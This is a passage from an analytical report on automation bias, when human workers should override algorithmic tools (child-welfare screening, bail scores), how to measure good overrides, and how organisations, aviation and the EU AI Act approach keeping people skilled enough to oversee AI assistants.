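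Workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases it flagged as mandatory. They were therefore somewhat more likely to override a mistaken flag, but they still went along with most of them. Some of those families may have deserved an investigation anyway, because a family that should have scored 17 is still at high risk. Below the highest scores, workers treated inflated scores much like correct ones. This would make sense if they thought it worse to miss an abused child than to investigate a family needlessly.

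De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that being able to open the original records helped workers. The fault affected the tool's queries but not the workers' own view of the data, so they had the kind of independent check that Ghanem recommends. The tool also showed only a score, with no explanation or summary of the facts behind it. A summary might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. That second possibility is a greater concern with assistants based on language models, which can summarise a whole file in confident prose.

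The workers had also learned to judge cases before the county had a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors, but their data can't answer this question of never-skilling. Practice may teach less in this job than in others, however, because screeners may not learn which of their decisions were wrong. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had recommended for investigation or turned away.

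The fault mainly tested whether workers could catch mistakes, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions with the corrected score, which has the same target as the faulty one. The study is good evidence that experienced people can often compensate for an assistant that malfunctions. It provides much less evidence about whether they can correct one that works as intended but has a different target from theirs.

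### Workers, the tool and race

If the tool's target leads to unfair decisions, workers might make up for that too. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny workers with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, because the original files sometimes confused one child with another. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*, with these results for cases in which workers had a choice:

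| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The hypothetical rule sends every child the tool rates as high-risk for investigation. These children are 58% of the total, more than the workers chose to investigate. The larger number of investigations could explain some of the rule's larger gap in investigation rates between Black and White children, but the gap is also larger in relative terms. Under the rule, Black children would have been investigated 36% more often than White children, compared with 16% more often when workers used the tool.

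One worker's reasoning shows how an override can narrow the gap. GroupLens' research summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes a worker who thought that someone's time in prison ten years earlier had no bearing on the family's present situation. That prison term might help predict whether a child will end up in foster care. The worker could accept this and still think it a poor reason to investigate the family today, which would be a divergence in targets rather than a mistake.

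Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and introducing it cut this gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers had co-written the report on the tool's development, so independent confirmation would be useful.

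Most of this improvement came from high-scoring cases, where the county's default was to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that when workers began to investigate more of these cases, the investigation rate rose slightly more for White children than for Black children. Following the tool more often in these cases could therefore narrow a gap that workers had created, while overriding it in other cases prevented a wider gap. The two findings are compatible, but they don't show whether workers should generally override more or less.

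A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the right children received visits. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer missed cases and fewer needless investigations for both Black and White children. But they defined both errors by whether the county later removed the child, which is what the tool predicts.

### A trial in Colorado

The strongest study of how workers use such a score measured something the tool had not been built to predict. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in one large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. They could see a score for only about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random by household. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the child's chance of removal to foster care within two years.

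The score summarised a family's history and did not include the new allegation. Workers knew this, and their training included examples of the consequences. A child with no history must still get an investigation if someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history and a high score should not get one if the new complaint doesn't legally amount to abuse or neglect. The teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

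Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and confirmed maltreatment.

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | Average of 0 | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
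| Hospital admissions with an injury, per child | 0.166 | Down 21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | Down about 60% | 0.004 |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6.0% | Up 5.1 percentage points | Below 0.05 |

All six components improved, which is encouraging, but the main result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. A simpler count of harmful visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10).

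Workers did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without access to the score, and access did not noticeably change the rate at any given score.

Teams with the score chose different children to investigate among those with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those turned away by teams without the score (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p < 0.1). Investigators also found injuries more often on the children they did visit. The teams were apparently better at telling who was in danger, using information that the score left out.

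The meeting notes suggest how the score helped. With it available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was about the same for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what had changed. This is plausible, but the changes in wording are small, and the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted workers to look harder at a family's past.

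An earlier draft of the paper reported that workers who had the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn that finding, because it depended on 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings that never used the tool. So the trial doesn't show that workers defied the score. They used it, but didn't treat it as a ranking of whom to investigate.

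### Would obedience have been better?

The researchers could not legally let the tool decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the tool by assuming that leaving out the children whom only the workers had chosen would do those children no harm. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the tool alone for any realistic estimate of an investigation's benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

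The same data can also test a more modest rule, under which a very high score would automatically lead to an investigation. When teams couldn't see the score, they turned away some children who would have scored 20, and those children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the children they turned away despite a score of 20 had later harm only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Workers who were free to override the score had therefore already achieved most of the benefit that a compulsory rule could have brought.

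The trial is the best evidence so far that people can work well with an assistant whose target differs from theirs. It is weaker evidence that long practice helps them do so, because Grimon and Mills did not vary or measure workers' skill, and they describe child protection agencies in general as having inexperienced staff and high turnover. The teams had the details of the allegation, colleagues to argue with, and a clear idea of what the score left out. An expert who lacks these may do worse than a beginner who has them. The trial also didn't test how well workers would decide if they lost the score after years of using it.

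Agencies remain divided over such tools. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite a 2021 survey in which 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. Los Angeles County and Illinois had shut theirs down, and Oregon did so in 2022. Grimon and Mills report that tools similar to theirs were in use in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California by February 2026, and that the Colorado tool had spread to other agencies since the trial. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that worries about racial disparities have stalled wider use.

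### When overriding does harm

Overrides have worked less well in other settings, such as bail decisions in Kentucky, where they made outcomes less equal. American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Albright, who found that the racial gap in detention in Kentucky grew after judges received such scores. Judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for White ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

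Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who also studied bail judges, found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative details. Grimon and Mills cite this study both as evidence of questionable overrides and as evidence that experts can correct an algorithm, and the split between the judges supports both readings.

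Having different aims from the algorithm is a weaker excuse for the bail judges than for the hotline workers. The law asks judges mainly to consider whether a defendant will return to court and whether he is dangerous, which is fairly close to the algorithm's target. All these judges were also experienced professionals compared with most users of AI assistants. If nine in ten override badly, a policy of keeping people skilled and trusting their discretion needs some way to identify those who don't.

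A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Margondai and colleagues, similarly found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Combinations tended to succeed when the person was already better than the AI. Grimon and Mills, drawing on the same work, add that it helps if people know where their own expertise lies.

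Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have made errors of omission by relying on automatic cues instead of looking for information themselves. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that complex tasks and time pressure make such errors more likely, and that having to answer to others for a decision makes them less likely.

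The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Child-welfare scores are forecasts, so the Allegheny workers may have been less inclined to over-rely on them than doctors are to over-rely on a scan reader.

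A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, so people have more to accept than they do with a number alone. Most participants in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues did not notice their writing assistant's bias. An Allegheny screener who distrusts a score of 4 only has to consider whether the family seems safe. If an assistant had also written three sensible paragraphs about why the family is safe, she would have to find the consideration it left out. The Colorado results are therefore a poor guide to how well people will override language models, which may already have taken into account the kind of details from the call that only the workers had in Colorado.

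### How a good override becomes an error

The evidence for and against overriding is hard to compare because studies often judge people by the outcome the assistant was built to predict. If a worker has another legitimate aim, her overrides may count as errors even when they achieve it.

The following five cases are invented. An agency's tool predicts whether the county will remove a child within two years, and it recommends a visit when the score is 15 or more. The worker overrides it in all five.

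| Report and score | Worker's decision | What happens | Judged by removal | Judged by the agency's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud music, long family record (19) | No visit | County removes the child 20 months later, after an unrelated event | Wrong | Right: the complaint was not about neglect |
| Fresh burn, no family record (3) | Visit | Parents accept help and the child stays home | Wrong | Right |
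| A complaint that an investigator found baseless last week (18) | No visit | The child stays home, safe | Right | Right |
| Toddler alone at night (17) | No visit, because she doubts the caller | County removes the child a month later | Wrong | Wrong |
| Repeated bruises (16) | No visit | The boy is hurt again, and his grandmother takes him in | Right | Wrong |

The worker was right in two of the five cases and the tool in three if we judge by removals. Those counts reverse if we judge by the agency's purpose. A researcher who had only the removal records would conclude that the worker should override the tool less often.

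In the case of the burn, the visit may be the reason the child could stay at home, but the records count the worker's decision as a false alarm because the child was not removed. Stapleton and colleagues point out that accuracy is inherently hard to measure when predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Removal records can also make a worker's decision look better than it was. In the case of the bruised boy, they count her decision as correct only because his grandmother stepped in before the county did.

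The Allegheny research shows how fragile these scores can be. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool's figure fell to 48.4% and the workers' rose to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate, even at predicting what the tool was built to predict. They also argue that judging workers by the tool's standard is like assessing players at "a game they are not actually playing".

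People can also use this argument to excuse bad overrides. The worker who doubted the caller about the toddler was wrong by either standard, and a judge who detains Black defendants more readily than equally risky White ones can't defend himself by saying he had other aims. An override deserves credit only if its aim is legitimate and the decision serves that aim. The Colorado study is persuasive because it checked this with hospital records instead of relying on the workers' own accounts. A study that judged the teams by how closely they followed the score, or by removals from home, would have found no clear benefit.

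### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would define a good decision in writing before anyone looks at how the workers or the tool performed. For child protection, the definition would include the harm an investigation prevents, the distress it causes a family that didn't need one, and the cases in which the law leaves no choice. People will disagree about some of these. In the table, somebody could argue that a visit about the loud music would have been worthwhile because of the family's record. If reviewers settle such questions only afterwards, they can defend almost any override. They should also judge each case without knowing what the tool recommended.

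Outcomes should be measured with something other than the tool's own target. Hospital records served this purpose well in Colorado, but they reveal little about the distress caused by a needless investigation. An agency that used them alone could conclude that it should investigate everybody. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem because access to the score did not change the number of investigations, so any improvement had to come from better choices about which families to investigate. A fuller test would also ask families how the investigations affected them.

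Researchers would also need to look at the cases in which workers agreed with the tool, because overrides alone don't show when someone should have objected and didn't. Those missed objections are where automation bias causes harm. A worker who overrides once a year and is always right may be a much worse safeguard than one who overrides weekly and is right two times in three.

Planted cases can show why a worker goes wrong. Some should contain a plain mistake, such as a score calculated from another family's records. Others should have a score that is accurate but a poor guide to the agency's question, such as a high score for a family whose problems a visit can't change. In at least a third of the cases, the tool should be right and the worker should have no reason to override it. A worker who catches the mixed-up records but follows every accurate score can detect faults but misses cases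 where the tool's target differs from the agency's. The work on Allegheny's software fault tested only whether workers could detect faults.

The test should also compare the outcome of the worker's decision with the outcome the assistant's recommendation would have produced, because rejecting a bad recommendation helps a child only if the worker's own decision is better. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same child. They can get closest by randomly assigning similar cases to different arrangements, as the Colorado trial did, and by including both workers who trained with the tool from their first day and workers who learned the job without it.

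## Which skills are worth their cost, and who should keep them?

Workers who learned the job without the assistant may be better at overriding it, but they need practice to keep the skill, and they could use that time to produce better work with the assistant's help. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant's aims diverge from the user's, how much harm results, and how well a skilled user can tell bad proposals from good ones.

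### The value of skill on an average task

The calculation below is an illustration with invented figures. An office sends out letters that an assistant drafts and a user checks. In a share $q$ of tasks, a divergence makes the draft harmful, and sending it causes a loss of $d$. The other drafts are good and worth $a$ each. A letter a skilled user writes unaided is worth $s$, which is less than $a$.

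A skilled user catches a share $r_1$ of the harmful drafts and replaces them with letters of her own. She also wrongly replaces a share $f$ of the good drafts, losing $a-s$ each time. An unskilled user catches a smaller share, $r_0$, and can only stop those letters, for a value of 0. For simplicity, suppose she never stops a good draft. The average task is then worth

$$V_{\text{skilled}} = q\,[\,r_1 s - (1-r_1)d\,] + (1-q)\,[(1-f)a + fs],$$

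$$V_{\text{unskilled}} = -\,q(1-r_0)d + (1-q)a.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from skill per task, before the cost of practice:

$$G = q\,[\,r_1 s + (r_1-r_0)d\,] - (1-q)f(a-s).$$

Let $a=100$, $s=60$, $d=200$, $r_1=0.7$, $r_0=0.3$ and $f=0.1$. If 5% of tasks involve a divergence, the skilled user averages 90.3 per task and the unskilled user 88.0, a difference of 2.3. If only 1% do, the skilled user averages 2.7 less than the unskilled user, because she loses more by wrongly replacing good drafts than she saves by catching bad ones. The break-even point is near 3.2%.

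Changing one assumption at a time can reverse these results.

| Assumption | Gain at 1% divergence | Gain at 5% divergence | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −2.7 | 2.3 | 3.2% |
| Skill doesn't help her notice harmful drafts ($r_1=0.3$) | −3.8 | −2.9 | 18.2% |
| She wrongly replaces only 2% of good drafts | 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.7% |
| A harmful letter costs 2,000 | 4.5 | 38.3 | 0.5% |
| Her own letters are worth only 20 | −7.0 | −2.9 | 7.8% |
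| The unskilled user wrongly stops 4% of good drafts | 1.2 | 6.1 | None: skill gains at any rate |

Rare divergences can justify keeping a skill if each one does enough damage. Reducing mistaken overrides also helps a great deal, so an employer might gain more from teaching people when to leave a draft alone than from teaching them to write better. The last row shows a limit of the simplification, because beginners do reject good work, and each mistake loses the full 100 when they can't replace what they rejected.

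Practising also reduces the benefit of keeping the skill. If the skilled user writes one letter in twenty unaided to stay in form, those letters are worth 60 instead of an average of 90.3. Her gain at 5% divergence falls from 2.3 to 0.8, and the break-even point rises to about 4.4%. At 5% divergence, practising on more than about one letter in thirteen would lose more value than the skill adds. She could lose less by writing her own version of a letter first and then sending the better of hers and the assistant's, but that takes extra time.

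### Which figures an employer can find out

The office can measure the value of good drafts and unaided letters by having someone grade both without knowing who wrote them. It can estimate the catch rates and the rate of mistaken overrides by planting test cases. It is harder to know how the catch rates will change over several years. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, found a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs, even though medicine is one of the better-studied fields.

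Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on the share of tasks with a divergence, which is the hardest figure to get. Override records barely help in estimating it. With the original figures, skilled users would override 13.0% of drafts if 5% were harmful and 10.6% if 1% were, so a manager who saw a rate of 12% couldn't tell whether the skill was worth keeping. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an assistant less over time, but a falling rate may mean either that people have stopped paying attention or that the assistant has improved.

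An audit would work better. If an independent reader checked 400 random letters and caught every harmful one, she would expect to find about 20 if 5% of letters were harmful, and about 4 if 1% were. She would need to know the work to judge the letters by what the office is trying to achieve. An office that had already let all its staff lose this skill would have to find such a reader elsewhere.

How bad a harmful letter is depends partly on a value judgement. A tenant who loses her home because of a faulty notice suffers a loss that doesn't appear in the office's accounts, so counting only complaints and refunds will make $d$ far too low.

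### Failures that arrive together

The formula treats each task separately, but thousands of people may use the same assistant. Suppose an update changes the assistant's target, and every draft it writes for 18 days is harmful. If no other drafts that year are harmful, the average rate is still about 5%. An office of skilled users could keep working, though its letters would be worse, while an unskilled office would have to stop once it noticed the problem. It couldn't send the work to other offices that use the same assistant, because they would have the same problem. In one respect, failures that come together are less dangerous than scattered ones, because they are easier to notice and the first person to spot the problem can warn everyone else.

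The formula also leaves out days when the assistant is unavailable. A task on such a day is worth 60 to a skilled user and nothing to an unskilled one, so an outage on 1% of days adds 0.6 to the average gain. The formula treats a stopped task as harmless, which is false for a patient who is getting worse. It also gives no weight to a person's interest in having a say over her own work.

Although the effort of practising falls on the user, much of the benefit goes to other people. When she finds a divergence, the developer may fix it for everybody, as happened in part after researchers exposed the bias in the hospital tool. Even well-informed users acting in their own interest will therefore tend to practise less than would be best for everyone, which is a reason for an employer, a professional body or a regulator to get involved.

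### Every user or a few

An employer can have every user keep the skill, have groups take turns working unaided, or keep a reserve of specialists and let everyone else rely on the assistant.

Part of the gain from skill needs only a reserve. At 5% divergence, the 2.3 consists of three amounts:

$$\underbrace{q\,r_0\,s}_{0.9} \;+\; \underbrace{q(r_1-r_0)(s+d)}_{5.2} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-q)f(a-s)}_{3.8}.$$

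Replacing the harmful drafts that unskilled users already stop is worth 0.9 per task, and a few specialists could write the replacements. Skilled users add 5.2 by catching harmful drafts that unskilled users miss, but lose 3.8 through mistaken overrides. A reserve of specialists who step in only when a user stops a letter therefore gains 0.9 per task, compared with 0.8 if every user keeps the skill by writing one letter in twenty unaided. The two options are close to tied before counting the cost of the reserve. At 1% divergence, the reserve still gains about 0.2, while training everyone makes the results worse.

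Such a reserve does nothing about the 70% of harmful drafts that unskilled users let through. It can do more if its members also check random letters. A specialist who reads 100 of them and catches 70% of the harmful ones has a 97% chance of finding at least one if 5% of letters are harmful, and about a 50% chance if 1% are. When the same divergence recurs, finding it once may be enough to get it fixed. Letters sent before then have already caused harm, so random checks work best where harm is small or reversible.

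Rotation is worthwhile only if it is brief. If everyone spends two weeks a year writing letters unaided, the practice reduces the gain by about 1.2 per task, leaving half of it at 5% divergence. With two months a year, the loss would be more than twice the whole gain. But the two-week plan works only if people stay skilled for the other fifty weeks. If the skill fades within a month or two, only those who had a recent turn can take over.

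### How quickly each could take over

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital group's 60 pharmacists each check 100 prescriptions a day with software, and that a skilled pharmacist can check 40 without it. Of the group's 6,000 daily prescriptions, 600 can't wait until the next day.

| Who can work unaided | Prescriptions checked per day without the software | When they can start |
|---|---|---|
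| All 60 | 2,400 | At once |
| A rotating group of 20 | 800 | At once where one is on duty, later elsewhere |
| A reserve of 6 | 240 | After the hospitals call them in |

If the software fails at one of ten similar hospitals, about 60 urgent prescriptions need checking, and the reserve can handle them. If a faulty update reaches all ten, the reserve can check 240 of the 600 prescriptions, while the rotating group can check all 600. A hospital group that plans for only one hospital failing at a time could therefore have a reserve that is far too small, especially if every site buys its software from the same supplier.

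A person called in from outside also lacks context. The operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the plant, and a reserve pharmacist would need to read up on patients whom the ward pharmacist already knows. A reserve suits work that can wait for hours or days. Human translators are already a reserve for the tenant with the broken boiler, provided enough people still find it worthwhile to become translators. When someone has to act within seconds, the person at the controls needs the skill herself.

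Some abilities serve so many tasks that it makes little sense to leave them to only some people. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, suggests that society treat a few as "non-negotiable", such as checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. This makes sense because someone who can check a sum can use that skill on her tax return, payslip and a builder's estimate, so the practice needed is small when spread over all these tasks.

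### Where the next experts come from

A reserve needs new members as its current ones get older and leave. If a reserve has ten members who stay for five years on average, it needs two new ones a year. If training takes three years, six people must be in training at any time. An employer who counts only the ten members will underestimate the reserve's cost.

Natali and colleagues describe how doctors learn by taking on progressively harder cases, with more independence, under supervision. When an assistant supplies the answers, beginners risk never acquiring the skill, which is called never-skilling. This is a particular problem with easy cases. An employer has good reason to give those to the assistant first, since it handles them well and experts find them dull, but beginners need them before they can manage anything harder.

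Learners also need the experts' time. According to Communications of the ACM, the researcher Matt Beane argues that AI helps senior programmers work faster but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside their seniors. A senior who used to give a junior the simple parts of a program can now give them to an assistant, which may save her time. But when she retires years later, the company has nobody who can replace her.

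One solution is to set aside a share of ordinary cases for trainees and have a specialist supervise them. This gives the specialists regular work, rather than leaving them to wait for a disaster, and helps keep them in practice. Those cases will be handled somewhat worse or more slowly, and when they involve patients, the supervisor must step in before a trainee's mistake harms one. It would be sensible to include some people who haven't learned the assistant's habits, so that their checks stay independent of it.

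### What aviation asks of pilots

A reserve pilot on the ground can't take over a flight, so aviation expects every pilot to keep the skill of flying by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, advises in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that each pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. This advice isn't legally binding, but some of the manoeuvres the document lists, such as recovering from a stall and taking off with a simulated engine failure, come from binding training rules.

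The FAA notes that pilots usually fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, mostly during take-off and landing. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more on ordinary flights, occasionally including whole departures and arrivals. The captain decides when, based on the weather, traffic, the crew's experience and the aircraft's condition. Practice adds little burden because pilots can do it when the workload is low, and they can rehearse dangerous situations in a simulator.

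Airlines should also test pilots with surprises. Pilots know the standard exercises so well that good results may be a poor guide to how they would cope with anything else. The FAA suggests, for example, a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust, on-screen steering cues or guidance from air traffic control. In accident and incident reports, weak mental skills repeatedly lead to manual-flying errors in abnormal situations, which fits the earlier simulator study of airline pilots.

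Even in a crew, some people can get too little practice. Long flights may carry extra pilots so that others can rest, and the extra pilots can spend many hours on board without handling the controls. The FAA wants airlines to give them regular turns in a control seat. Other industries that plan to rely on reserve staff should also make sure they practice, since being on standby doesn't give them any.

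It remains unclear how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Its guidance draws on studies of accidents and incidents in which poor control of the aircraft's path played a part. Such studies can show that the skill matters, but not how many hours of practice a particular pilot would have needed to maintain it.

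The case for keeping manual skills is unusually strong in aviation. A crash is disastrous, nobody can pause a flight to call an expert, and pilots largely agree with autopilot designers about what makes a flight safe. Flying practice therefore prepares them mainly for malfunctions. But a hiring manager whose software selects for the wrong qualities could practise reading applications every week and still need something more, such as information about the candidates the software rejected.

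### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out its main rules on human oversight in two articles about "high-risk" systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system in a safe state. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

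These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk because they are part of products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

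Neither article explicitly requires the overseer to be able to do the system's work. A recruiter could understand the software's limits, know about automation bias and have full authority to reject its ranking, yet be unable to assess 500 applications herself. On a plain reading, the Act requires competent oversight but lets the employer decide whether overseers need the skill to do the work unaided.

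There are two arguments for reading more into it. One is that "necessary competence" depends on the job. If stopping a system leaves a patient in danger, it is hard to call someone a competent overseer when neither she nor anyone nearby can take over. The other is that Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a system when they have reason to think that even its proper use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital that suspends a system will have to do the work some other way or not at all. The Act gives organisations a practical reason to keep some unaided skill, but it doesn't specify how much or who should have it.

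The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring people to do the task themselves in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But they are checking a match the system has already proposed, and the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

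A separate duty in the Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to support its development, and added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Even the original duty would not have ensured that staff kept their professional knowledge, since a pharmacist could know a great deal about AI and still have forgotten which dose is dangerous for a child.

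Competence will be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that no clear standard yet exists for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Professional regulators may be better placed to set one. The AI Act leaves other legal duties in force, so a medical regulator could require pharmacists to pass an unaided test, much as aviation authorities do with pilots.

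### Four ways to keep people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues list measures for organisations that use AI agents. Four relate most directly to skill: regular work without AI, judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, rotation, and planted errors. They draw on earlier research but do not test the measures, and they call for others to evaluate them.

Regular unaided work has the simplest rationale, since people forget skills they don't use. It should also leave an organisation with somebody who still understands the job. But some unaided work may not be enough. In the colonoscopy studies, detection fell among the Polish doctors even though they still did some procedures without AI. Unaided practice is a reasonable precaution, but none of the studies tested it as a remedy, so it is still uncertain how well it works and how much is needed.

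Asking people to record their own judgement before the assistant's answer can sway them has better evidence behind it, but only for reducing over-reliance while they are using the assistant. The experiments mentioned earlier don't show that people could work better alone a year later. Recording judgements also gives the employer a running record of unaided work to compare with the outcomes. However, someone who has committed herself to an answer may defend it against a better one. In the office example, the gain from skill at 5% divergence disappears if she wrongly replaces about 16% of good drafts instead of 10%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

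Rotation can mean switching between tasks or switching between working with and without an assistant. Moving a tired supervisor from checking letters to checking invoices may restore her attention, but if an assistant drafts both, she doesn't practise drafting either. Moving her between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job does give her practice. This second kind of rotation is a way to schedule unaided work, and it is just as uncertain how long the benefit lasts.

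Planted errors mainly measure skill. Out of 20 faulty draft letters, a user who catches 70% would find about 14 and one who catches 30% would find about 6. That difference is clear enough to act on, but three or four drafts would show little. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If the user improves after retraining, the retraining is probably the reason, though finding out what she missed may also teach her something. Users may learn to recognise the planted errors or come to see them as surveillance, and someone must make sure that the faulty letters never reach a client.

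An employer could find out whether any of these measures preserves skill by introducing it in randomly chosen teams and testing everyone without the assistant a year later. The test would need to measure how well people notice harmful drafts as well as how well they write letters, since noticing counts for more in the calculation.

Pay and targets could undo all four. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking, and the same targets discourage practice. An hour of unaided work lowers the number of letters a person sends that day. Her manager will see the drop in the weekly figures, which won't include the divergence she might have learned to catch.
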